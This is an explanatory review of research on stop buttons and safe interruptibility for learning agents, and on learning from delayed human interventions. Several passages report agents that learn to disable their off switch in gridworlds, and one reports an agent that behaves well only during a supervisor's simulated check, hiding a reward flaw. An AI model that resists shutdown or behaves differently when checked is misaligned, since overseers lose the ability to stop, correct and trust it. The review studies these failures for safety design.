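*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine learning model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if the model includes uncertainty, so a model that produces a single best guess is a risk even if the guess is usually good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to what the person communicates. It requires the robot's preferences about the task to stay independent of its preferences about being on or off, so that the robot neither blocks nor causes a shutdown.

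Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to many steps and let both sides learn. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' rewards, an agent that benefits from acting more independently can't make the person worse off by doing so. They treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet.

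In a grid world, an agent started with a fixed route that ran through lava. The simulated overseer didn't know the destination and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer when it was near the lava, the overseer learned to pay attention there, and the agent reached its goal without touching it. The same approach reduced safety violations when two language models, one in each role, practised simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock.

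However, the designers' reward already penalised safety violations, so the agent was learning when to ask and did not have to infer what counts as a violation from the overseer's decisions. The overseer also can't stop an agent that has decided to act, so this protection depends on the agent having learned when to ask.

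## The press as a control the agent should not learn from

In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch alone because a press is useful evidence about what the person wants. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong instead treat a stop as a safety measure and want the agent to learn its task as if the stop had never happened. Otherwise, an agent that loses reward when stopped may learn to prevent stops.

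Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the reward was right and the shutdowns were sensible. If the robot could disable its shutdown button, outside work would earn 1 on average again, so the robot would also have a reason to disable the button.

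The warehouse robot ends up with much the same incentive as an RLIF agent, even though nobody penalises it for being stopped.

### What counts as safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption scheme with three parts:

- I(h) is the probability that an interruption should begin after the history h. It could be 1 when the button is down and 0 otherwise.
- π_INT is the policy the agent has to follow during an interruption, such as standing still.
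- θₜ is the probability that a call for an interruption takes effect at step t. It rises towards 1 over time.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is then

θₜ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

The scheme changes the agent's behaviour but not its environment. In the data the agent learns from, a stop looks like the agent's own choice to stand still.

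An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any I and any π_INT, with some schedule for θ that rises to 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says more simply that the agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, however many interruptions it has experienced.

MIRI regards safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. It concerns people overriding an agent's everyday actions, whereas an earlier proposal, utility indifference, tried to make agents indifferent to programmers changing their goals.

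### Why Q-learning ignores stops and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After every step, they move the value of the latest action towards a target. The targets differ only in which next action they use:

| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest value |
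| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent really took, even if a supervisor forced it |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy |

Suppose the delivery cart can go through a busy crossing or take a detour worth 8. Driving on from the crossing is worth 10, but on 30% of visits the supervisor halts the cart there for the rest of the run, and it earns nothing more. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning values the approach to the crossing at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it always uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa averages over the actions taken, including the halts, and gets 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 6.3.

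The Sarsa cart therefore takes the detour, while the Q-learning cart uses the crossing despite the halts. If the carts could prevent the halts, the Sarsa cart would gain 1 by doing so, because it could swap the detour worth 8 for a crossing worth 9. By the Q-learning cart's estimates, preventing the halts would gain it nothing.

Orseau and Armstrong's fix is Safe Sarsa, which bases its estimate on what the cart's own policy would have done at the crossing. The policy would nearly always drive on, so the estimate is also close to 9. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

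### Buttons that sometimes fail

One of those conditions is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its rate of random exploration falls towards zero. If the supervisor halted the cart on every visit to the crossing and the halt always worked, the cart would never learn the value of driving on. θ therefore has to start below 1, so some presses do nothing.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the following schedule for the exploration rate ε and for θ leaves enough room to explore:

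εₜ = c / log t and θₜ = 1 − c′ / log t

Here c and c′ are constants above 0 and no larger than 1. If c′ is 1, about 14% of presses would fail at step 1,000 and about 7% at step 1,000,000. If c′ is 0.01, about 0.07% would fail at step 1,000,000, but the agent would explore much more slowly wherever the supervisor tends to stop it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the guarantee would still hold if θ rose faster.

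These slow schedules account for an operator who tries to interrupt the agent at every step. A supervisor who presses the button only occasionally leaves the agent plenty of chances to explore, so a real one could probably be far more reliable.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. It describes the agent only after unlimited experience and doesn't limit how long the agent might avoid stops while it is still learning. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fits poorly with a stop button, which people need most when a mistake would be permanent.

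Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including ones where mistakes can be permanent. That agent is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. They leave two practical cases open. The first is policy search, where the algorithm adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. The second is a scheduled stop, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. An agent should prepare for a scheduled stop, but it can't if it acts as though no stop will ever come.

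### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent must walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the run ends. A button elsewhere on the grid turns this interruption off, but reaching it takes extra steps.

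If the direct route takes 10 steps and the route via the button takes 14, the rewards work out as follows:

- Direct route: 50 − 10 = 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −30.
- Route via the button: 50 − 14 = 36 every time.

An agent that maximises its reward will use the button. Leike and colleagues want it to ignore the button, so they also keep a hidden safety score that counts only uninterrupted runs. The direct route scores 40 on this measure, and the route that uses the button scores 36.

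Two deep reinforcement learning agents trained for a million steps each. A2C, which learns the value of its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on a small change to the program. When the interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up into a wall, the program had to record "up". The agent then correctly learned that going up leads nowhere, and its estimate for going left didn't change. If the program had recorded "left", the agent would have treated the interruption as part of its environment and learned that going left often fails in that cell.

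### Simple fixes that fall short

A Q-learning agent can therefore still learn to prevent stops. In *Enter the Matrix*, an agent earned 10 points per step in a goal cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that took control of the agent and moved it away from the goal. An agent that left the button enabled earned 5,655 points per trial. When the person pressed the button during training, the agent learned to disable it first and earned 9,945 points, close to the maximum of 9,967. Each press had reduced the agent's reward both during the interruption and on the way back to the goal.

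Several simple fixes have problems. Pausing learning during a stop doesn't help if the stop still shortens the time the agent has to earn reward. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors doesn't help either, because the agent can discover by trial and error that certain actions lead to longer runs. The designer could add reward to make up for what the agent loses in a stop, but adding too little leaves an incentive to avoid stops, and adding too much gives the agent a reason to seek them.

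Deleting the interrupted runs can also mislead the agent. If the warehouse robot's owner deleted every run that ended in a rainy shutdown, the remaining data would suggest that it never rains.

*Enter the Matrix* proposes switching the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation during a stop, so that it keeps earning simulated reward while a person moves the real machine. In the grid, this agent earned the full 9,967 points and never disabled the button. But the method needs a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality, and while that is easy to build for a grid, it would be very hard to build for a street.

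### Which algorithms adapt to interruptions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a more general account. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that action a happens in state s if the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act.

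An agent could respond to such a supervisor in two ways. It could steer towards situations with fewer interruptions, as it does when it walks to the button, or it could change its policy so as not to trigger an interruption at the current step. Langlois and Everitt worked out which algorithms have an incentive to do either, and then trained four of them on the off-switch gridworld and on a second grid with a bottle of whisky:

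| Algorithm | Interruption of the current action | Later interruptions | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores | Ignores | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (works like Safe Sarsa) | Ignores | Ignores | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | Ignores | Adapts | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts | Adapts | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most total reward, so anything that affects that total can affect which variants are kept.

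The whisky gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent moves at random 90% of the time and has trouble reaching the goal. A Q-learning agent drinks it for the same reason that it leaves the off switch alone: its learning rule assumes it will always be able to carry out its best action. An agent that ignores interference with its actions will also ignore damage to itself, unless the designer records the two differently. If the program recorded the action the agent had chosen before the whisky randomized it, the Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky.

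Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which next action it uses in its target. Leike and colleagues explained their results by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, but that explanation is incomplete because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

### When several agents learn together

Even if each agent is safely interruptible on its own, a group of them may not be. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road.

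El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one that doesn't require an optimal policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Under their definition, agents must keep exploring, and what an agent learns from a given state and action must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning agents can meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own, because then they can't tell when a partner's move was forced.

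Their solution is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and drop those steps from the data. This avoids the bias in the warehouse example because interruptions in their model depend on the state and the chosen actions, not on how a step turned out.

### Drones that lose track after an override

An agent with a memory can be worse off after an interruption even if it learns nothing from it. Conrad, Panda and colleagues studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), using a simulated drone that had to reach a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. The drone could detect its destination for only 5 steps out of every 45, so it had to remember where it was going. A version without memory succeeded about 10% of the time, even with just three other aircraft.

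The researchers flew each test twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a supervisor taking over for one or two seconds. They excluded flights with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds after it, to avoid blaming the drone for the supervisor's mistakes. In 15% of the pairs, the drone collided after the override but did not collide in the normal flight. In 23%, it failed the mission in the flight with the override but completed it in the normal one.

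Part of the damage came from the drone's memory, which kept updating during an override while the drone flew a path it hadn't chosen. When Conrad and colleagues copied this memory into the twin, which was still on its normal path, the twin's collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after the override made collisions more common, because the drone also lost information it still needed. Long overrides did more harm than short ones. With a single 20-step override, 48% of missions failed, compared with about 30% with four 5-step overrides.

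Telling the drone about the override helped. Conrad and colleagues gave it two extra inputs: the action it had last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. Across three designs that used these inputs, later collisions fell from 15% to 4–6%, and lost missions fell from 23% to 7–14%. In a test where a human operator took over, lost missions fell from about 65% to 21–25%, though that test had one operator and 40 flights per design. The whole study took place in simulation.

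Conrad and colleagues trained the drone by policy search, one of the cases Orseau and Armstrong left open. Their program skips the usual policy update for steps when the supervisor is in control, because the drone's proposed action had no effect on what happened. This does not achieve safe interruptibility, because the steps before an override still get credit or blame for what happens during it. The drone had little opportunity to exploit this, since overrides in training came at random times. If overrides had depended on how the drone flew, the same method could have taught it to avoid or seek them.

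### Separate signals for stopping and teaching

An agent that learns nothing from stops will keep making the mistakes that lead to them. The cart would make the same steering mistake on every trip, and the supervisor would have to catch it every time.

In an extreme case from Langlois and Everitt, an agent could earn a reward of 2 by doing a task properly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first checked the agent's behaviour in simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. The Q-learning agent began by doing the task properly. After it discovered the flaw, the supervisor aborted nearly every real attempt. The agent's average reward fell close to −3 and stayed there in all 100 training runs.

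Langlois and Everitt still consider the Q-learning agent one of the better ones, because its constant failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy earned more reward by behaving well only in the check, which hid the flaw. But the Q-learning agent's failures are useful only if somebody notices them and corrects the reward.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the agent can learn from the reward what it doesn't learn from the stop. This works less well the more reliably the supervisor prevents mistakes. If the supervisor always halts the cart before it reaches the lane line, the cart never receives the low reward for crossing it.

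It is better to use one signal for stopping and another for teaching. The supervisor could halt the cart with a button that has no effect on the cart's learning, and later mark the steering mistake on a recording. The mark could go on step 4, where the mistake happened, even though the press came at the end of step 8. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest that people could use a learned reward to teach an agent that disabling any off switch is bad.

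Separate controls for stopping and correcting also fit current guidance for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, tested a method with two channels for human input. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses and offers two possible actions, and the person picks one or rejects both. Later, the person compares recorded clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent learns directly to choose what the person prefers, so it has no reward to lose when someone interrupts it. Frye and Feige report that the method solved several of the safety problems in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, including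 agents learning to avoid interruptions. However, a program that gave perfect answers stood in for the person. The agent also learned from both channels, so the experiment did not test a stop button that the agent does not learn from.

Separate signals can also become linked again. If the supervisor reviews only the runs they stopped, marks will come only after stops, and an agent that learns to avoid marks could do so by preventing stops. To avoid this, the supervisor would also have to review some runs that nobody stopped and mark the same wrong steer there.

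## Which action was the mistake? Late and early presses

A supervisor who reviews a recording can mark the cart's exact wrong steer, but a button press during the run gives the cart only the time of the press, which can be later or earlier than the mistake. Presses come late because people need time to react, wait to see whether the cart will recover by itself, or can't see a small error until it has grown. Sometimes people press early because they see an error coming.

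These causes need different remedies. Reaction times fall within a fairly narrow range, so a program can allow for them with a formula. The time a person waits before deciding to press has no such range, because it depends on how much they trust the agent and how bad the error looks. With an early press, the faulty action isn't in the record yet, so searching further back makes things worse.

The supervisor pressed the button half a second after the cart began to cross the line, which is about how long people take to react. Reaction time doesn't explain the 1.5 seconds between the end of the cart's wrong steer and the start of the crossing.

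### How quickly people press

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how well people keep up with an agent. Online workers watched a program move through a maze and pressed one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. The program chose correctly 80% of the time.

| Time between moves | Wrong moves that people caught | Right moves that people confirmed | Average delay for wrong moves |
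|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 53% | 74% | 0.54 s |
| 1.0 s | 53% | 70% | 0.45 s |
| 0.5 s | 22% | 56% | 0.20 s |

These figures leave out everyone who labelled fewer than half of the moves, which at the fastest speed was 43% of the participants. Most people said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per move to label everything correctly.

People probably didn't react faster at higher speeds, even though the recorded delays were shorter. If someone responds to one move after the next has begun, a program that counts from the latest move will record a short delay and attribute the response to the wrong move. An average of 0.2 seconds is about as fast as anyone can respond, so many of those presses were probably late reactions to the previous move, or guesses. The cart also acts every half second, so its supervisor would have the same problem.

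### How TAMER spreads the blame

Knox and Stone built an allowance for reaction time into TAMER. They assume that each press targets exactly one recent action, and that a known probability density f(x) describes the delay x between the action and the press. Suppose an action began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The probability that the person meant that action is then the area under f between those two times:

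cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Knox and Stone call this the action's credit. The credits add up to 1, because the press must have targeted one of the actions. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car, they used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which has a density of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

The cart's step 8 ran from 0.5 seconds before the press up to the press itself. Only the part between 0.5 and 0.2 seconds before the press counts, so its credit is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. Step 7 gets the remaining 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The wrong steer began 2.5 seconds before the press and gets no credit.

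A designer could choose a different distribution, so the table below adds two. The first is a long-tailed gamma distribution with the parameters of an example that Knox and Stone plot, here starting at 0.2 seconds. The second is a uniform distribution that reaches back 3 seconds.

| Step | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | Gamma | Uniform, 0.2 to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (normal driving) | 0% | Under 1% | 18% |
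| 4 (wrong steer) | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 0% | 4% | 18% |
| 6 | 0% | 17% | 18% |
| 7 | 25% | 49% | 18% |
| 8 (crossing the line) | 75% | 29% | 11% |

TAMER then predicts the press by multiplying its prediction for each step by that step's credit and adding the results. It shifts each step's prediction in proportion to its credit. Suppose the cart keeps a separate prediction for each step, all starting at 0. With a step size of 0.2 and a press worth −1, the first distribution lowers the prediction for step 8 by 0.15 and the one for step 7 by 0.05.

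The widest distribution does assign some blame to the wrong steer, but it assigns just as much to the normal driving at step 3. A method that learns from discounted penalties could learn to distinguish the two over many runs, since a press doesn't usually follow normal driving. TAMER can't learn this distinction because it skips every step without feedback.

Knox and Stone accept that a press won't always target a single action, but they expect the error to be small because their method spreads the credit over several recent steps. They leave tasks like the cart's, where a trainer can't judge behaviour soon after it happens, for future work.

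### What happens when the learner ignores the delay

*DQN-TAMER* describes a test of how much delayed feedback harms a learner that does not account for the delay. A simulated observer watched an agent in an 8 × 8 maze and gave +1 for each move that took it closer to the goal and −1 for every other move. In the version with delays, the feedback came at once in 30% of cases, one move late in 60% and two moves late in 10%. An agent that turned away from the goal just after a good move would therefore often receive +1 for turning away.

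One learner added the feedback to its reward for the latest move. It did better than an agent with no feedback when the feedback was immediate, but only about as well when the feedback was delayed. The researchers also say that treating delayed feedback as immediate can make a learner do worse than it would with no feedback, though their maze results don't show this.

Their own algorithm, also called DQN-TAMER, keeps one estimate Q̂ of the maze's reward and another, Ĥ, of the observer's feedback. It applies each piece of feedback equally to the last few moves, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

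α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so after 10,000 steps it is about 37% of its starting value. This algorithm learned well despite the delays, even though it treated delays of zero, one and two moves as equally likely.

The assumed average delay of 1 move was close to the true average of 0.8. The separate estimates and the shrinking weight would also have limited the damage from any mistimed feedback, so the allowance for delay accounts for only part of the success. The simulated observer judged every move by the same rule and never waited to see what the agent would do next.

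### People who wait

Real supervisors do wait. Teegavarapu and colleagues, who recorded eight people supervising simulated robots, used the recordings to build a model of when people step in. It compares the robot's prospects now with its prospects k steps ago. A takeover is likely if

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

where V is the estimated value of a state and δ is the least progress a person will put up with.

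On recordings the researchers had held back, the progress model identified 61% of the moments when someone was intervening. A model based only on the quality of the robot's current action identified 45%, and random guessing identified 8%. However, only 17.5% of the moments the progress model flagged were real interventions, compared with 11.4% for the single-action model. So people seem to respond to a whole stretch of behaviour, but most of their timing remains hard to predict.

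Simulated supervisors with the wrong timing can also make the wrong algorithm look best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with four real people on two tasks. Simulated supervisors that reacted to lack of progress produced the same ranking. Those that reacted to single bad actions produced a different ranking that favoured HG-DAgger, the method that copies a person's corrections.

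*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports several kinds of delay noticed while collecting takeovers in a driving simulator. Sometimes the person didn't react in time. Sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited in case the car recovered, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues describe all of this with a single threshold. They assume that the person has a private cost c*(s, a) for every action and keeps a running total over the last w steps. The person takes over when

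c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α

An attentive person has a low threshold α and steps in early, while a distracted or trusting person has a high one. A single very bad action can exceed any threshold immediately.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for the cart's wrong steer, 0.5 for each step towards the line and 2 for crossing it. The total penalty is 1 after step 4, 2.5 after step 7 and 4.5 after step 8. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.8 would press at step 4, and one with a threshold of 3 would press at step 8, though both object to the same steer.

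The learner doesn't know α, so the method, called Learning from Delayed Interventions or LfDI, asks the person for a rough version of it. People are bad at estimating exact numbers, so there are only four labels:

| Label | The agent's situation when the person stepped in |
|---|---|
| 1 | It had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down a little |
| 2 | It was less than 10 steps from a crash, had slowed down a lot or had missed a clear chance to finish |
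| 3 | Only immediate help could save the run |
| 4 | It had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it |

The person can give these labels after all the driving is over.

The labels let the program compare stretches of driving from different runs. Suppose stretch A ended in a press with label 3, and stretch B passed without a press while the supervisor's label was 2. The cost of A was above 3 and the cost of B was no more than 2, so A was worse. If the label for B had been 4, the program would not rank the two, because a supervisor that tolerant might have let A pass as well. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), by contrast, counts every stretch without a press as acceptable, however inattentive the supervisor was.

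LfDI uses these comparisons to train its own cost function c(s, a). It turns the total costs of the two stretches, C(A) and C(B), into a probability that A was worse, e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B)). Pref-GUIDE does the same with ratings. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. If both totals are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If C(A) rises to 2 while C(B) stays at 0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

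This preference loss depends only on each stretch's total cost. The cart could assign the whole cost of 2 to the wrong steer, or all of it to crossing the line, and the loss would be the same. Other runs help somewhat, since assigning a high cost to the normal driving at step 3 would also raise the total for many harmless stretches. But if a wrong steer always ends in a crossing, the comparisons can't determine how to divide the cost between the two.

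A second loss provides some of the missing information. The program takes an action a* that the expert chose, adds random noise ε to it and trains the cost function to charge for the size of the noise:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

If the supervisor has ever driven straight at the spot where the cart goes wrong, the cart learns that steering away from straight is penalized there. The rule would also penalize harmless differences from the supervisor's driving, such as keeping slightly to one side of a wide lane.

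Finally, the program trains the policy π to minimise

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

The second part copies the expert and applies only to steps where the expert was driving. The first part applies to every step, including those before a takeover, so the cart can learn to avoid the steering mistake even though the supervisor took over only after the cart had crossed the line.

### What the labels were worth

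Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervision in three simulated traffic situations. In the first, Highway, a car had to get as far as possible along a busy four-lane road in 500 steps. A run failed if the car crashed or left the road.

| Method | Distance | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| LfDI with noisy labels | 706 | 58% |
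| LfDI without the second loss | 381 | 99% |
| Asking people to compare pairs of clips | 513 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% |

For the noisy labels, the researchers ignored what the expert had said about each takeover and used the level of lateness that the program had set as the expert's target, which it raised as the car improved. With these labels, the distance fell by about a quarter, so accurate labels helped, but LfDI still did much better than the other methods.

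EIL's cars drove fastest but always failed. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL took the supervisor's silence as approval, so risky driving looked safe when the supervisor was merely late to take over. They tried labeling the last 5 steps before a takeover as bad, then the last 30, but the 30 steps included both good and bad actions, which didn't deserve the same penalty. They finally trained EIL to treat steps as good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover.

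The benefits were smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger 61%. At an intersection where the car had to turn left across traffic, LfDI completed 51% and HG-DAgger 52%, although LfDI failed in 40% of runs, compared with 45% for HG-DAgger. The other cars in this simulator sometimes crashed and blocked the road, which limited how often any method could complete the turn. The highway task also had the most takeovers, more than 2,200, far more than most people would be willing to provide.

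These driving tests compare ways of learning from late takeovers, but they don't measure how much the lateness reduced performance, because no group of supervisors was always prompt. Zhu and colleagues came closer with a simulated humanoid robot. People found the robot too difficult to control, so a trained program took over whenever the robot's actions had differed too much from the program's, and the researchers varied how much difference triggered a takeover. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 when they came late.

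The late takeovers therefore lowered the score by about 20%. In a test with 150 late takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863, which would recover roughly 60% of that loss. However, most of these averages have a spread of around 300 points. Asking for comparisons between clips did almost as well, at 3,739.

The program that took over had no reaction time or lapses in attention, and it always made the right correction. "Delay" in this test means how much error the program allowed before taking over, not a number of seconds. The 20% is good evidence that HG-DAgger can learn less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, but it is a poor guide to how much a human supervisor's delays would reduce learning.

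### Rewinding before the correction

Robots that can retrace their movements can handle a late press more simply. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), the robot keeps a record of its positions over the last three seconds. When the operator presses a button, the robot moves back through these positions to an earlier point, and the operator demonstrates the right action from there.

Backing the cart up by three seconds, from 4.5 to 1.5 seconds, would be enough to put it just before the wrong steer. The supervisor could then demonstrate driving straight on.

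*ARMADA* (2025) reports that rewinding made people's corrections more useful. Over three rounds of training, its robots' success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers. The difference was large when robots had to hang a mug on a holder. A dropped mug can land on its side, where even a human operator has trouble picking it up, so corrections that start after the fall help little.

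Rewinding has limits. Reversing the robot's movements won't repair a broken mug, and backing the cart up on a road won't return the traffic to where it was. The operator also still has to decide how far back to go. A three-second record would often have been too short for the stop commands in the *Mirror Eyes* experiment.

### Presses that come before the mistake

Early presses make a method like TAMER err in the opposite direction. Suppose the supervisor can tell that the cart is about to steer the wrong way and presses at 2.0 seconds, just before it does. With the Mountain Car distribution, TAMER would assign 75% of the press to step 3 and 25% to step 2. Both steps were normal driving, and the wrong steer would again get no blame.

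In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) report that people in informal tests sometimes gave feedback on things an agent hadn't done yet. They compare this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The child has done nothing harmful so far, and the adult is reacting to what they think will happen next.

TAMER was adapted for Nexi, a two-wheeled humanoid robot that could go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or stay. While Nexi carried out one action, it announced the next one aloud ("left", for example). The trainer had four buttons. Two were for praising or criticising what the robot was doing or had just done, and the other two were for praising or criticising the action it had announced.

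The program kept a separate list of recent announcements and used the same delay formula to decide which one a press referred to. Each press matched to an announcement produced a training example containing the robot's predicted state, the announced action and the trainer's verdict. The program trained the same model on these examples and the ordinary ones. Nexi could therefore learn that an action was bad without taking it, which matters most when the action would be dangerous.

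The physical robot learned to face its trainer and to keep a set distance. In simulation, it also learned to follow the trainer and to stay away. Knox and colleagues expected feedback on plans to improve learning considerably, but the system was a prototype and they had not yet run their planned experiments comparing training with and without that feedback.

Announcements also have to come early enough. If the cart announced each action one step ahead, its supervisor would have half a second to hear it, judge it and press. Xu and colleagues' participants took 0.54 seconds on average to mark a wrong move at the slowest speed, so the cart would have to announce actions at least two steps ahead, and its plans might change in the meantime. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that conveying an action before taking it is hard and slow for most robots, so people usually have to guess what the robot will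 do.

A supervisor who mistakenly expects the cart to steer wrong may press the button when it was going to drive straight on. The press is then evidence of the supervisor's distrust rather than a fault in the cart's plan. A spoken announcement or a display of the predicted path, like the one in Predictive Preference Learning, would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Brain signals as a press

When people see an error, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can record this change in an electroencephalogram (EEG). An agent could in principle use this signal as a mistake mark, and the person would not have to make any effort or decide to press a button.

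The signal is no faster than a key press once the time to decode it is included. Xu and colleagues' program analysed 0.8 seconds of recording for each move, whereas the online workers took 0.54 seconds to press a key. The signal's advantage is that each piece of recording is already matched to a move, at least if the moves are far enough apart. Their agent moved every 1.5 seconds during the recordings. With the cart's half-second steps, 0.8 seconds would cover parts of at least two actions.

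Across 12 people, the decoder recognised 73% of the wrong moves and 70% of the right ones. The online workers had caught 53% of the wrong moves and confirmed 74% of the right ones, but they worked anonymously from home, so the comparison is biased towards the laboratory results.

At these accuracies, the decoder's alarms would be unreliable for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If 20 of every 100 moves are wrong, the decoder flags about 15 of them but also 24 of the 80 right moves, so most of its alarms are false. If only one move in 100 is wrong, about 98% of the alarms are false. A single alarm is then very weak evidence of a mistake, so a learner has to average over a great many.

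Averaging can still work. Xu and colleagues had five people watch 20 games in advance, trained an extra reward on the decoded signals and gave it to an agent learning a maze. The agent learned about 2.25 times as fast as without human feedback. The decoder also worked fairly well on a game it had not been trained on, so it may not need new labelled errors for every task.

More recently, Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past several obstacles. For most of the 12 people whose brain signals Kim used, the decoder was 70% to 90% accurate. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals, 54% with an engineer's detailed reward, and none with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions.

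Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) found in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* that the weight given to the brain signals made a large difference. A robot arm trained without them succeeded in 22% of attempts. A weight of 0.3 raised this to 37%, but 0.5 lowered it to 14%, apparently because the arm became too cautious. In Kim's earlier experiments, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best. The two studies turned the signals into rewards in different ways, so a designer can't simply copy the weight from one to the other.

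Both studies replayed old recordings of people who had watched a different robot, so no one was observing either arm. Kim's study replayed the recordings in two-second pieces. The experiments show that a learner can benefit from signals of this quality, but not that a live observer would produce them at the right moments.

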